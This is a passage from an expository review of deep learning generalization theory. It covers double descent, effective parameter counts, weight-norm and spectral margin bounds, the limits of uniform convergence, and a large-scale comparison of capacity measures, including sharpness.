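Near the threshold, some combinations of features barely vary in the training data, and fitting the noise along them takes very large coefficients. Past the threshold, the model can spread the same fit over more features, so the coefficients shrink and the variance falls. The bias rises because 100 samples determine only 100 directions, and the smallest-norm solution has no component in the others. With 1,000 features, it captures on average only a tenth of the squared length of $\beta$.

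In this table, the second descent never brings the error below that of the best model, which has 50 features. The model with 1,000 features does only slightly better than always predicting zero, which has an error of 5. The norm is also a misleading predictor here. By the formulas of Hastie and colleagues, the squared norm of the fitted coefficients is about 6 at $p = 50$ and 0.6 at $p = 1{,}000$, but the model with the smaller norm has more than four times the error.

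Large models do better if small ones leave out relevant features. Suppose that 200 features matter, again with squared coefficients that add up to 5, and the model uses a random selection of them. The omitted features then act as additional noise. With 50 features the expected error is 8.6, and no model with fewer than 99 features does better than 5, the error of using none. With all 200 features the expected error is 3.5. This advantage depends on not knowing which features are most useful. When Belkin, Hsu and Xu add the features in order of usefulness, the best model has no more features than samples.

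Hastie and colleagues found a more favorable case, in which the features are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables. Each added feature gives more information about those variables, so the error can keep falling however many are added. They also showed that the peak depends on leaving the model unregularized. In the table's setting, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty on the squared norm of the coefficients has lower error than the smallest-norm solution at every $p$.

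### The peak in deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern deep networks. In one experiment, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, at different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data. They deliberately made 15 percent of the training labels wrong. Label noise makes the peak more pronounced.

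Since deep networks have no simple threshold at $p = n$, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with close to zero training error. They conjectured that raising this number reduces test error when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may increase test error when the two are close. Longer training also raises effective model complexity, and they found that test error could fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

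More data can also hurt, because it moves the threshold. In the linear example, a model with 110 features has a variance of 0.85 with 50 samples and 11.1 with 100. Nakkiran and colleagues found settings where quadrupling the training set made a deep network worse.

Practitioners seldom see the double descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) attributes this to early stopping and other regularization, and notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

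The peak can also disappear without any change in the parameter count. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Near the threshold, single networks had an average test loss of 8.66 because they assigned high probability to wrong classes. They also trained networks of the same width with added noise and averaged their predictions to approximate an average over all plausible weights. This gave a loss of 2.30, the same as assigning every class a probability of 10 percent. The high loss at the peak therefore came largely from relying on a single arbitrary fit.

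Making image generators larger can be harmful, even past the interpolation threshold. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and during training they see each image with many different noise patterns. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained such models with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 photographs of faces. As the models grew, test loss began to rise long before the interpolation threshold, and after the peak it leveled off above its earlier minimum. The training objective causes this, because the function that minimizes it reproduces the training images. But with early stopping, the largest models performed best.

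### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent results from the choice of quantity plotted on the horizontal axis. They reexamined Belkin and colleagues' results for decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that the way of adding parameters changes partway through each experiment.

The switch from one way of adding parameters to another is easiest to see with decision trees. A tree can grow only until it fits every training example, so Belkin and colleagues added parameters beyond that point by averaging increasing numbers of full-grown trees. Test error follows the usual U-shaped or L-shaped curve as leaves are added, but only falls as trees are added. Joining the two curves produces double descent. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching from leaves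 to trees earlier.

In linear regression the switch happens automatically at $p = n$. Up to that point, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit from the data. Beyond it, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to a regression on $n$ combinations of the features, and further features only improve those combinations.

To measure complexity on one scale, they used the fact that all these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If $s(x)$ is the list of weights for an input $x$, the effective number of parameters is

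$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average of } \|s(x)\|^2 \text{ over the inputs of interest.}$$

A method that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest of $n$ training examples puts weight $1/k$ on each, so its effective number of parameters is $n/k$. Calculating this number requires no test labels, but the result depends on the inputs used. On the training inputs, a model that fits exactly has $n$ effective parameters, whatever its size, because it returns each example's own label. On new inputs, the number can fall as the model grows. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

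In the worked example, the effective count on new inputs is 100 times the variance. It comes to 102, 1,000, 1,111, 101 and 11 for the five rows of the table, so by this measure the model with 1,000 coefficients is the simplest. The count describes the peak well, but partly by definition, because it measures how strongly noise in the labels affects predictions.

The effective count also doesn't determine the error. In the problem with 200 relevant features, the models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same effective count (102 and 101) but errors of 8.6 and 3.5. This fits Curth and colleagues' observation that adding trees or surplus features lowers the whole U-shaped curve as well as moving models along it. Someone comparing two models by effective count would also need to know which curve each is on.

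Their study left out deep networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended the count to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that larger ones don't necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen images. But the result depends on the measure. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) uses a different one, based on the similarity of features, and concludes that double descent is real for random features and random forests.

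*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposed effective dimensionality, which uses the curvature of the training loss to count the directions in weight space that the data determine. It requires only training data and tracked test performance well among models with nearly zero training loss. Curth and colleagues later objected that in linear regression, effective dimensionality doesn't fall once $p$ exceeds $n$, so it can't explain the second descent there.

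### How much networks fit in practice

All these arguments assume that a network with more parameters than examples can fit anything. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, tested this assumption by measuring effective model complexity. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it reached 100 percent training accuracy, they started again from new random weights with a larger sample. They repeated this until the network failed to reach that accuracy, and checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss rather than stopping too soon. Most of the main experiments used a set of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes.

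Networks trained in the standard way often fit far fewer examples than they had parameters. With random labels, the number of examples they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count but stayed well below it. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks had 24 to 35 parameters per CIFAR-10 image. Networks could fit far more examples with the weights used to prove the VC lower bound, which store information in their digits.

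Convolutional networks trained on correct labels were an exception because they fit more images than they had parameters. Fully connected networks can also do this when the data is easy. The 32-unit network of Neyshabur and colleagues fit 50,000 digits with only 3,520 weights. Whether a network is "overparameterized" therefore depends on the labels and the architecture as well as on the number of parameters and training examples.

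The optimizer also affected how many examples the networks fit. In these experiments, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small batches of examples, fit more examples than gradient descent on the full training set did. This was unexpected because many researchers think the randomness of stochastic gradient descent limits overfitting.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that networks generalized better when they could fit many more correctly labeled examples than randomly labeled ones. Unlike the parameter count, this difference depends on the labels, so the random-label argument doesn't rule it out as a predictor. Measuring it takes a lot of compute, because each network size requires a series of training runs on both kinds of labels.

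## 2015 to 2019: bounds built on the size of the weights

The random-label experiment didn't rule out capacity measures computed from the trained weights, and Bartlett's 1998 theorem gave a reason to try them. Between 2015 and 2019, theorists looked for norms that would keep bounds small for deep networks with far more parameters than training examples.

### Four ways to measure the weights

The weights of a layer form a matrix $W$, with one row for each unit and one column for each input to the layer. Two common measures of its size are

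$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|W\|_\sigma = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|Wx\|}{\|x\|}.$$

The **Frobenius norm** $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The **spectral norm** $\|W\|_\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and its weights are random with a standard deviation of about 0.03, its Frobenius norm is about 32 but its spectral norm is only about 2. The spectral norm is smaller because it depends only on the direction the layer stretches most.

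The **path norm** covers the whole network. It multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the absolute values of these products. Another version adds up the squares of the products instead. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the path norm to networks with skip connections, biases and max pooling, and evaluated the resulting bounds for ResNets on ImageNet.

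The **distance from initialization** is $\|W - Z\|_F$, where $Z$ holds the layer's random weights before training. These weights contain no information about the training examples, so a bound that counts only the change from them may be much smaller.

To get one number for a deep network, theorists often multiply the norms of its layers, since each layer can magnify the output of the one before. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, list a bound in which the number of training examples required is proportional to

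$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\prod_{i=1}^{L} 4\,\|W_i\|_F^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin and $L$ the number of layers. This doesn't depend on the parameter count, but the factors of 4 alone come to about a million for ten layers.

### A network with two weights

The smallest ReLU network shows why the choice of norm matters. It computes $f(x) = v \cdot \max(0, wx)$ and predicts the positive class if the output is above zero. Suppose one training example in the positive class has $x = 0.5$, so its margin is the output.

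| Weights | Margin at $x = 0.5$ | Frobenius norm of all weights | Path norm | Path norm ÷ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 2$, $v = 3$ | 3 | 3.6 | 6 | 2 |
| $w = 20$, $v = 0.3$ | 3 | 20.0 | 6 | 2 |
| $w = 2$, $v = 30$ | 30 | 30.1 | 60 | 2 |

In the middle row, $w$ is 10 times as large as in the top row and $v$ is one tenth as large. The function is the same, but the Frobenius norm of all the weights is more than five times as large. A measure that can change while the function stays the same can't determine the test error. The path norm avoids this problem because it multiplies the weights along each path, so the two changes cancel.

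In this tiny network, the product of the two layers' norms equals the path norm. With more hidden units, they can differ. In a network with two hidden units and all four weights equal to 1, both the path norm and the product of the Frobenius norms are 2. Multiplying the incoming weight of one unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function and the path norm unchanged, but raises the product to 10.1.

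In the bottom row, only the last layer is ten times larger. Every output is also ten times larger, so no predicted class changes, but all the norms rise, including the path norm. Dividing the path norm by the margin cancels this increase, because both grow by the same factor. Dividing by the margin also works for products of layer norms, but not for the Frobenius norm of all the weights, which doesn't grow in proportion to the output.

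Comparing norms without margins is especially misleading after training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Once a network labels every training example correctly, further training can still lower this loss by enlarging the network's outputs, so the weights keep growing. As Neyshabur and colleagues explain, the final norm therefore depends mostly on when training stopped.

Using the margin without a norm doesn't work either. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that such a bound would be invalid. Scaling up the last layer's weights would make the bound arbitrarily low without correcting any errors.

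### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined spectral norms with margins. For a ReLU network with layers $W_1, \dots, W_L$, they defined the spectral complexity

$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\|W_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

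The product limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input. The sum measures how far each layer is from a reference matrix $M_i$ that the theorist picks in advance, which can be zero, the initial weights or, for a ResNet, the identity matrix. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ is the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights, added up over all units.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such network and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

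$$\text{error} \le \text{share of training examples with margin at most } \gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{B R}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\ln h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $B$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, $h$ is the largest layer width or input size, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. In words, a network generalizes well if it classifies most training examples by a margin that is large compared with how strongly it can magnify its inputs.

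The parameter count doesn't appear in the bound, and the width appears explicitly only in a logarithm. The bound can still be enormous because it depends on the most each layer could stretch any input. If ten layers each leave the size of real images unchanged but could stretch some other input by up to a factor of 2, the product of their spectral norms is 1,024.

Bartlett and colleagues therefore tested whether their measure followed the generalization gap, rather than whether the bound was tight. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels. During training, the product of the spectral norms tracked the gap closely, unlike the ordinary norm of the weights. The product kept growing after the gap leveled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

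Margins alone barely distinguished true labels from random ones. When divided by the spectral complexity, the margins were clearly larger for true labels. By the same measure, CIFAR-10 was harder than MNIST, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay did not visibly change the normalized margins.

### Norms, margins and sharpness compared

Distinguishing true labels from random ones is an easy test, since the gaps differ so much. Neyshabur and colleagues added two harder tests. A good measure should also identify the better of two networks that fit the same training data, and it should fall when a wider network has a lower test error. They compared sharpness and four norm-based measures divided by the margin: the product of the Frobenius norms, two path norms and the product of the spectral norms.

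When VGG, a convolutional network, was trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, all four norm measures were higher with random labels than with true ones. The difference grew with the number of training images, as it should, because each random label is one more thing to memorize. Sharpness should also be higher with random labels, and it was for larger networks, but it was lower for smaller ones.

To get networks that fit the same data but differ in test error, they trained VGG on 10,000 correctly labeled images plus a varying number of randomly labeled ones. Every network labeled the 10,000 images perfectly, but both test error and the norms rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness again predicted test error poorly. This supports the norms as predictors, though the networks differed in an unusual way, since some had memorized more random labels than others. Ordinary choices, such as the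 learning rate, might affect norms differently.

Network width was the hardest test for the norm measures. In a repeat of the 2014 experiment on MNIST, test error kept falling as the network got wider. All the norm measures also fell up to 128 hidden units, but beyond that the product of the Frobenius norms and the path norm that adds absolute values rose. The path norm that adds squares did better, but its bound also multiplies it by the number of hidden units, which cancels the benefit.

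Rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the predictions, which is also a weakness of unnormalized norms. Neyshabur and colleagues proposed combining sharpness with a norm in a PAC-Bayes bound. The combination did better than sharpness alone in the first two tests, but it also failed to explain the benefit of using more than 128 units.

Each of these comparisons used a handful of networks, and the evidence was curves rather than rank correlations. Jiang and colleagues later tested many of the same measures on thousands of networks.

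Measuring from the initial weights helps with width. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a bound for networks with one hidden layer that uses a path norm of the distance from initialization:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} |v_j|\,\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\|,$$

where $w_j$ are the incoming weights of unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ their starting values and $v_j$ its output weight. Suppose that each of $h$ output weights is $1/\sqrt{h}$ and training changes the incoming weights of only one unit. This sum is then $\sqrt{h}$ times smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms, because it multiplies the change by that unit's output weight alone.

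Lei and Xie computed the bound for networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, or airplanes and automobiles. It stayed below 100 percent at every width, even for a network with over 200 million weights trained on 13,007 images. None of the earlier bounds they computed stayed below 100 percent in all settings. This is progress, since *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still describes norm-based bounds as vacuous for networks with more parameters than examples. But guessing gets about half the answers right in these tasks, so a bound just below 100 percent would not show that a network does better than guessing. Lei and Xie also varied the width but not the number of training examples, which had caused problems for norm bounds in 2019.

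### More data, larger bounds

More training data usually lowers test error, so a bound should fall too. VC bounds fall roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The norm bounds also have $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator, but their numerator depends on the trained weights, which can change with $n$.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter measured how much bounds based on the size of the weights change with the number of training images. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on 128 to 32,768 MNIST images, updating the weights after each image. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training each one when 99 percent of its training images had a margin of at least 10.

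As the training set size $n$ grew, test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. These increases outweighed the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator of the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and of a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues, so both bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Quadrupling the data therefore cut the test error by 45 percent but made the bounds about 2.6 times as large. Anyone who used these bounds to choose between a network trained on 1,000 images and one trained on 30,000 would pick the first, which has the higher test error.

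The bounds were also vacuous, with values in the tens of thousands or higher. Using the median margin instead of one that 99 percent of the images reach didn't stop the growth, and neither did changing the width to 128 or 2,000. Other changes to the training did:

| Network and training | Change in test error when data quadruple | Change in bound |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one image per update | −45% | +157% |
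| Depth 5, 32 images per update | −46% | −27% |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −38% | −9% (main term, at best) |

The bounds therefore do not always grow with the amount of data, but even in the better cases they fell much more slowly than the error. With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, smaller batches gave a slightly lower test error than large ones, but the bounds were about a hundred times larger. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noisier updates from small batches move the weights further from their starting point without harming the predictions.

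### A classifier that uniform convergence can't explain

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that in some cases no norm can solve this, because the problem lies in uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error for every classifier in some class at once. A smaller class allows a tighter bound, so they consider the smallest one that could work, which contains only the classifiers that training produces from typical training sets.

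Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates. The signal is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance $32/D$, so the squared length of the noise is about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up $y$ times the input over all the examples.

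With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates, one can work out the score for the correct class by hand:

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise part is large for a training example because the weights include a copy of that example's own noise. The noise in a new example is almost unrelated to the weights, so it rarely outweighs the signal. The classifier labels every training example correctly and mislabels only about one new example in 30,000. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong.

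A reversed training set is just as likely to occur as the original, because normal variables are symmetric around zero. This is what defeats uniform convergence:

1. A bound with 95 percent confidence may ignore some training sets, as long as a random training set is among the remaining, typical ones at least 95 percent of the time.
2. The reversed version of a random training set is also typical at least 95 percent of the time. Both are typical at least 90 percent of the time.
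3. So there is a typical training set $S$ whose reversed version $S'$ is typical too, and whose classifier has a tiny true error but gets everything in $S'$ wrong.
4. The bound has to cover this classifier on $S'$, where its measured error is 100 percent and its true error is close to zero. The bound must therefore be close to 100 percent.

Excluding $S'$ for this one classifier doesn't help, because the bound has to exclude the same 5 percent of training sets for all classifiers. Making the class smaller doesn't help either, since every classifier in it may already have a tiny true error. Bounds that give each classifier its own value fail for similar reasons.

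The usual norm bound for this classifier doesn't improve with more data either. The norm of the weights is about $6\sqrt{n}$ and the margins stay near 36, so the norm divided by the margin and $\sqrt{n}$ stays at about 1/6 however many examples there are. The bound remains far above the true error, though it doesn't grow with more data as the bounds in the MNIST experiment do.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar failure in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell whether points in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. The moved points have the same distribution as the originals, so the same argument applies.

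They conjectured that ordinary deep networks also learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points. They didn't prove this for networks trained on real images. Their proof covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the true error can lie above or below the training error. A strictly one-sided bound could avoid the problem they identified, but they knew of no easy way to make the existing methods one-sided, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem in their examples. Training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay, might also avoid it.

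### Replies

The result doesn't contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability means succeeding on every distribution, while the examples here concern one training algorithm on one distribution.

In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) dispute how much can be learned about neural networks from the spheres. If a ReLU network has no biases (the constants added to each unit's weighted sum), multiplying its input by 1.1 also multiplies its output by 1.1. The output keeps its sign, so the network gives a training point and its copy on the other sphere the same label. Because the two spheres have different labels, the network misclassifies the copies of all the training points it classifies correctly.

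They analyzed infinitely wide networks and proved that accuracy on the moved points depends on the size of the output bias and the number of training examples. In their experiments, including those with a network of ordinary width, this accuracy jumped from 0 to 100 percent once the output bias was large enough. They concluded that the failure occurs because only distance from the center determines the class in this data, and that it doesn't carry over directly to other datasets. The spheres are therefore weaker evidence about image classifiers, but the proof for the linear classifier is unaffected.

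Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the trained classifier $h$ and apply it to a stand-in instead. For any surrogate classifier $Q$, the expected generalization gap of $h$ is the expected value of

$$[\text{true error}(h) - \text{true error}(Q)] + \text{gap}(Q) + [\text{training error}(Q) - \text{training error}(h)].$$

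The surrogate should behave much like $h$ but depend less on the details of the training set, so that uniform convergence can bound its generalization gap.

In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of the bits are ones. The classifier is right everywhere except on inputs that differ from a training input in every bit. Flipping all the bits and labels in the training set again produces an equally likely set on which the classifier is almost always completely wrong. The surrogate replaces the first $k$ bits of each training input with random bits, which leaves the expected true error unchanged and barely raises the training error. For 1,000 training inputs of 100 bits each, their theorem bounds the expected gap by 1.4 percent when $k$ is 20 and by about 0.001 percent when $k$ is 30.

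Negrea and colleagues also treated linear regression with more features than samples, using the smallest-norm fit to noiseless labels as the surrogate. Their argument works under the same conditions on the features that Bartlett and other colleagues had already used to prove good generalization. They originally claimed slightly weaker conditions, but had to correct an error.

How much a surrogate explains depends on the other two terms. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate that is the same for every training set, so its gap is easy to bound. But one still has to show that adding the noise weights back does little harm, which follows from the randomness of the noise, not from uniform convergence. If a surrogate ignores the training data entirely, the equation becomes a tautology. Negrea and colleagues therefore describe their method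 as separating the part of generalization that uniform convergence explains from the part it doesn't.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) bounds the error without uniform convergence. It identifies a range of problems, between two thresholds, in which the trained classifier generalizes although uniform convergence fails. Its "extremal margin" bounds apply to classifiers whose margin is close to the largest possible. They can guarantee a low error where a classical margin bound can't, because the classical bound covers every classifier with a merely large margin.

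## 2019 and 2020: forty measures tested on thousands of networks

Before 2019, most tests of norm bounds compared a few networks that differed in one respect, such as width or the number of random labels. Jiang and colleagues thought such tests could mislead, because the setting that varies may change the norm and the generalization gap separately. They also considered random labels an artificial way to create networks with different gaps. They therefore trained more than 10,000 networks, systematically varying seven ordinary settings, and computed about 40 capacity measures for each.

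### 2,187 networks with nearly the same training loss

All the networks were convolutional and consisted of identical three-layer blocks. There were three values of each setting:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |
| Batch size | 32, 64 or 128 images |
| Dropout | 0, 25 or 50 percent |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp |
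| Learning rate | three values for each optimizer |
| Weight decay | zero and two other values for each optimizer |

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, and the optimizer is the algorithm that updates the weights. The combinations make $3^7$, or 2,187, networks. Jiang and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, repeated the experiment five times, and ran it once on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers.

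The researchers stopped training each network when its loss on the training data reached 0.01, and discarded those that never got there. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalization gap. The final losses still differed slightly because the researchers estimated them from 100 random batches. Even these small differences had a tau of 0.149 with the gap, higher than that of some norms.

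### Changing one setting at a time

Plain tau compares each network with every other network, so most pairs differ in several settings at once. If one setting has a large effect on the gap, a measure can get a good tau by tracking that setting alone. These invented networks differ in depth and learning rate:

| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
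| P | Shallow | Low | 30 | 20 points |
| Q | Shallow | High | 40 | 18 points |
| R | Deep | Low | 10 | 12 points |
| S | Deep | High | 20 | 10 points |

The measure ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so tau is 0.33. But the pairs it misranks, P–Q and R–S, are the ones that differ only in learning rate. Anyone who used this measure to choose a learning rate would pick the worse one at both depths.

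Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a second score, $\Psi$ (psi), which only compares networks that differ in a single setting. For depth, they divided the 2,187 networks into 729 groups of three that were identical in everything but depth. They computed tau within each group and averaged the results to get $\psi_{\text{depth}}$. After doing the same for the other six settings, they took the average:

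$$\Psi = \frac{\psi_{\text{depth}} + \psi_{\text{width}} + \dots + \psi_{\text{optimizer}}}{7}.$$

In the invented example, $\psi$ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so $\Psi$ is 0. The hypothetical measure that tracks only depth would reach a tau of 0.362 on the real networks but has a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

A high $\Psi$ still doesn't prove that a measure affects generalization, and Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step toward identifying causes.

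No measure could realistically reach a $\Psi$ of 1, because changing one setting often changes the gap very little. A nearly ideal predictor, used as a benchmark, ranked the networks by their true gaps plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It had a tau of 0.714 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.487.

### Parameter counts and spectral norms ranked networks backwards

These are the CIFAR-10 results for some of the main measures. The last two columns give $\psi$ for depth and width.

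| Capacity measure | Tau | Psi | Depth only | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
| VC dimension (upper bound) | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.240 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.166 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.170 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.178 |
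| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.269 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.360 |

The parameter count has a negative score mainly because it predicts larger gaps for deeper networks. When two networks differed only in depth, the deeper one had the smaller gap about 95 percent of the time. Wider networks also had smaller gaps, but only in about 59 percent of comparisons. The other five settings don't change the parameter count, so each contributes zero, and $\Psi$ is (−0.909 − 0.171)/7, or −0.154.

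This doesn't mean that adding parameters shrinks the gap. Depth had by far the more consistent effect, even though doubling the width of these networks roughly quadruples the parameter count and doubling the depth only about doubles it. The VC bound has the same $\Psi$ as the parameter count because it also rises with both depth and width. Its tau is worse because it gives extra weight to depth.

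The spectral bound did even worse. It adapts the 2017 spectral margin bound to convolutional networks, with zero as the reference for the weights. It ranked about 77 percent of all pairs backwards, and its $\psi$ was negative for all seven settings. With the initial weights as the reference, tau fell further, to −0.576.

Part of the problem is that the bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms, and this product tends to grow with every added layer. Jiang and colleagues replaced the product of the squared norms with their geometric mean times the number of layers. This can't change the order of networks with the same depth, but it reversed the order of networks with different depths. Tau rose from −0.559 for the plain product to 0.102, while $\Psi$ stayed negative at −0.223. The same change raised the tau of the product of Frobenius norms from −0.297 to 0.418, one of the highest in the study.

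Dropout and the learning rate caused problems that no correction for depth could fix. More dropout nearly always reduced the gap but tended to increase the norms, so $\psi$ for dropout was −0.516 for the parameter norm and −0.833 for the distance from initialization. Higher learning rates also went with smaller gaps but moved the weights further from their starting point. This contradicts theories in which networks that stay close to their initial weights generalize better. Jiang and colleagues checked whether weight decay was responsible, since it pulls weights toward zero instead of toward their initial values, but the distance still ranked networks backwards among those trained without it.

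Earlier experiments had found larger spectral norms in networks trained on random labels. The two findings are compatible because memorizing random labels may require larger weights, but dropout and learning rates also change weight size, and those changes need not involve memorizing.

The path norm did best among the norms in the table. Its $\psi$ was positive for all seven settings, though only barely for the learning rate (0.049).

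These results varied little between training runs. The standard deviation of tau over the five repetitions was below 0.004 for every capacity measure in the table. On SVHN, each measure's $\Psi$ had the same sign as on CIFAR-10. Plain tau was less consistent across the two datasets, and for the distance from initialization it changed from −0.263 to 0.177.

### Sharpness

Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness by finding how much they could change a network's weights before its training error exceeded 10 percent.

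They did this in two ways. One adds random noise to the weights and measures the average training error. The other, which follows a 2016 proposal by Keskar and colleagues, finds the most harmful change within a given limit. In this worst-case version, $\alpha$ is the largest limit such that changing each weight by up to $\alpha$ can't raise training error above 10 percent. The capacity measure is $1/\alpha^2$, so a network that tolerates only small changes gets a high value.

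A single limit for all the weights treats large and small weights very differently. A change of 0.1 hardly affects a weight of 2 but can reverse the sign of a weight of 0.05. The **magnitude-aware** version therefore makes the limit nearly proportional to each weight. It uses the largest $\alpha'$ that satisfies

$$\max_{|u_i| \le \alpha'|w_i| + 0.001} \text{training error}(w + u) \le 10\%,$$

where $w_i$ is a weight and $u_i$ the change to it. The capacity measure is $1/\alpha'^2$.

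This also helps with the rescaling problem. The earlier two-weight network computes the same function with $w = 2$, $v = 3$ as with $w = 20$, $v = 0.3$. Increasing $v$ by 0.1 raises the output by 3 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. Increasing $v$ by 10 percent raises the output by 10 percent in both cases.

Plain worst-case sharpness had a tau of 0.399 and a $\Psi$ of 0.406. The magnitude-aware version had the best results in the study, with a tau of 0.484 and a $\Psi$ of 0.516. It ranked about 74 percent of pairs correctly, and its $\psi$ was positive for all seven settings. Its $\Psi$ was slightly higher than that of the true gap plus noise.

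Sharpness is also an ingredient of PAC-Bayes bounds, and Jiang and colleagues took its success as support for that approach. But the full bounds predicted less well than the ingredient. With the noise version of sharpness, the main term of such a bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|w - w_0\|^2}{4\sigma^2 n}},$$

where $w_0$ is the guess fixed before training, $\sigma$ the amount of noise the network tolerates and $n$ the number of training examples. With zero as the guess, this bound had a tau of 0.293. With the initial weights it had a tau of only 0.064. The full bound built on magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness had a negative tau for both guesses. The good result for sharpness is therefore weak evidence for the bounds that contain it.

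The ranking of the measures also depended on when training stopped. With training stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the path norm did better than magnitude-aware sharpness on both tau (0.389 versus 0.361) and $\Psi$ (0.345 versus 0.256).

A few measures of the training process were informative too. The variance of the gradients at the end of training had a tau of 0.311 and a positive $\psi$ for every setting. Networks that took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps, which goes against the idea that fast training leads to good generalization.

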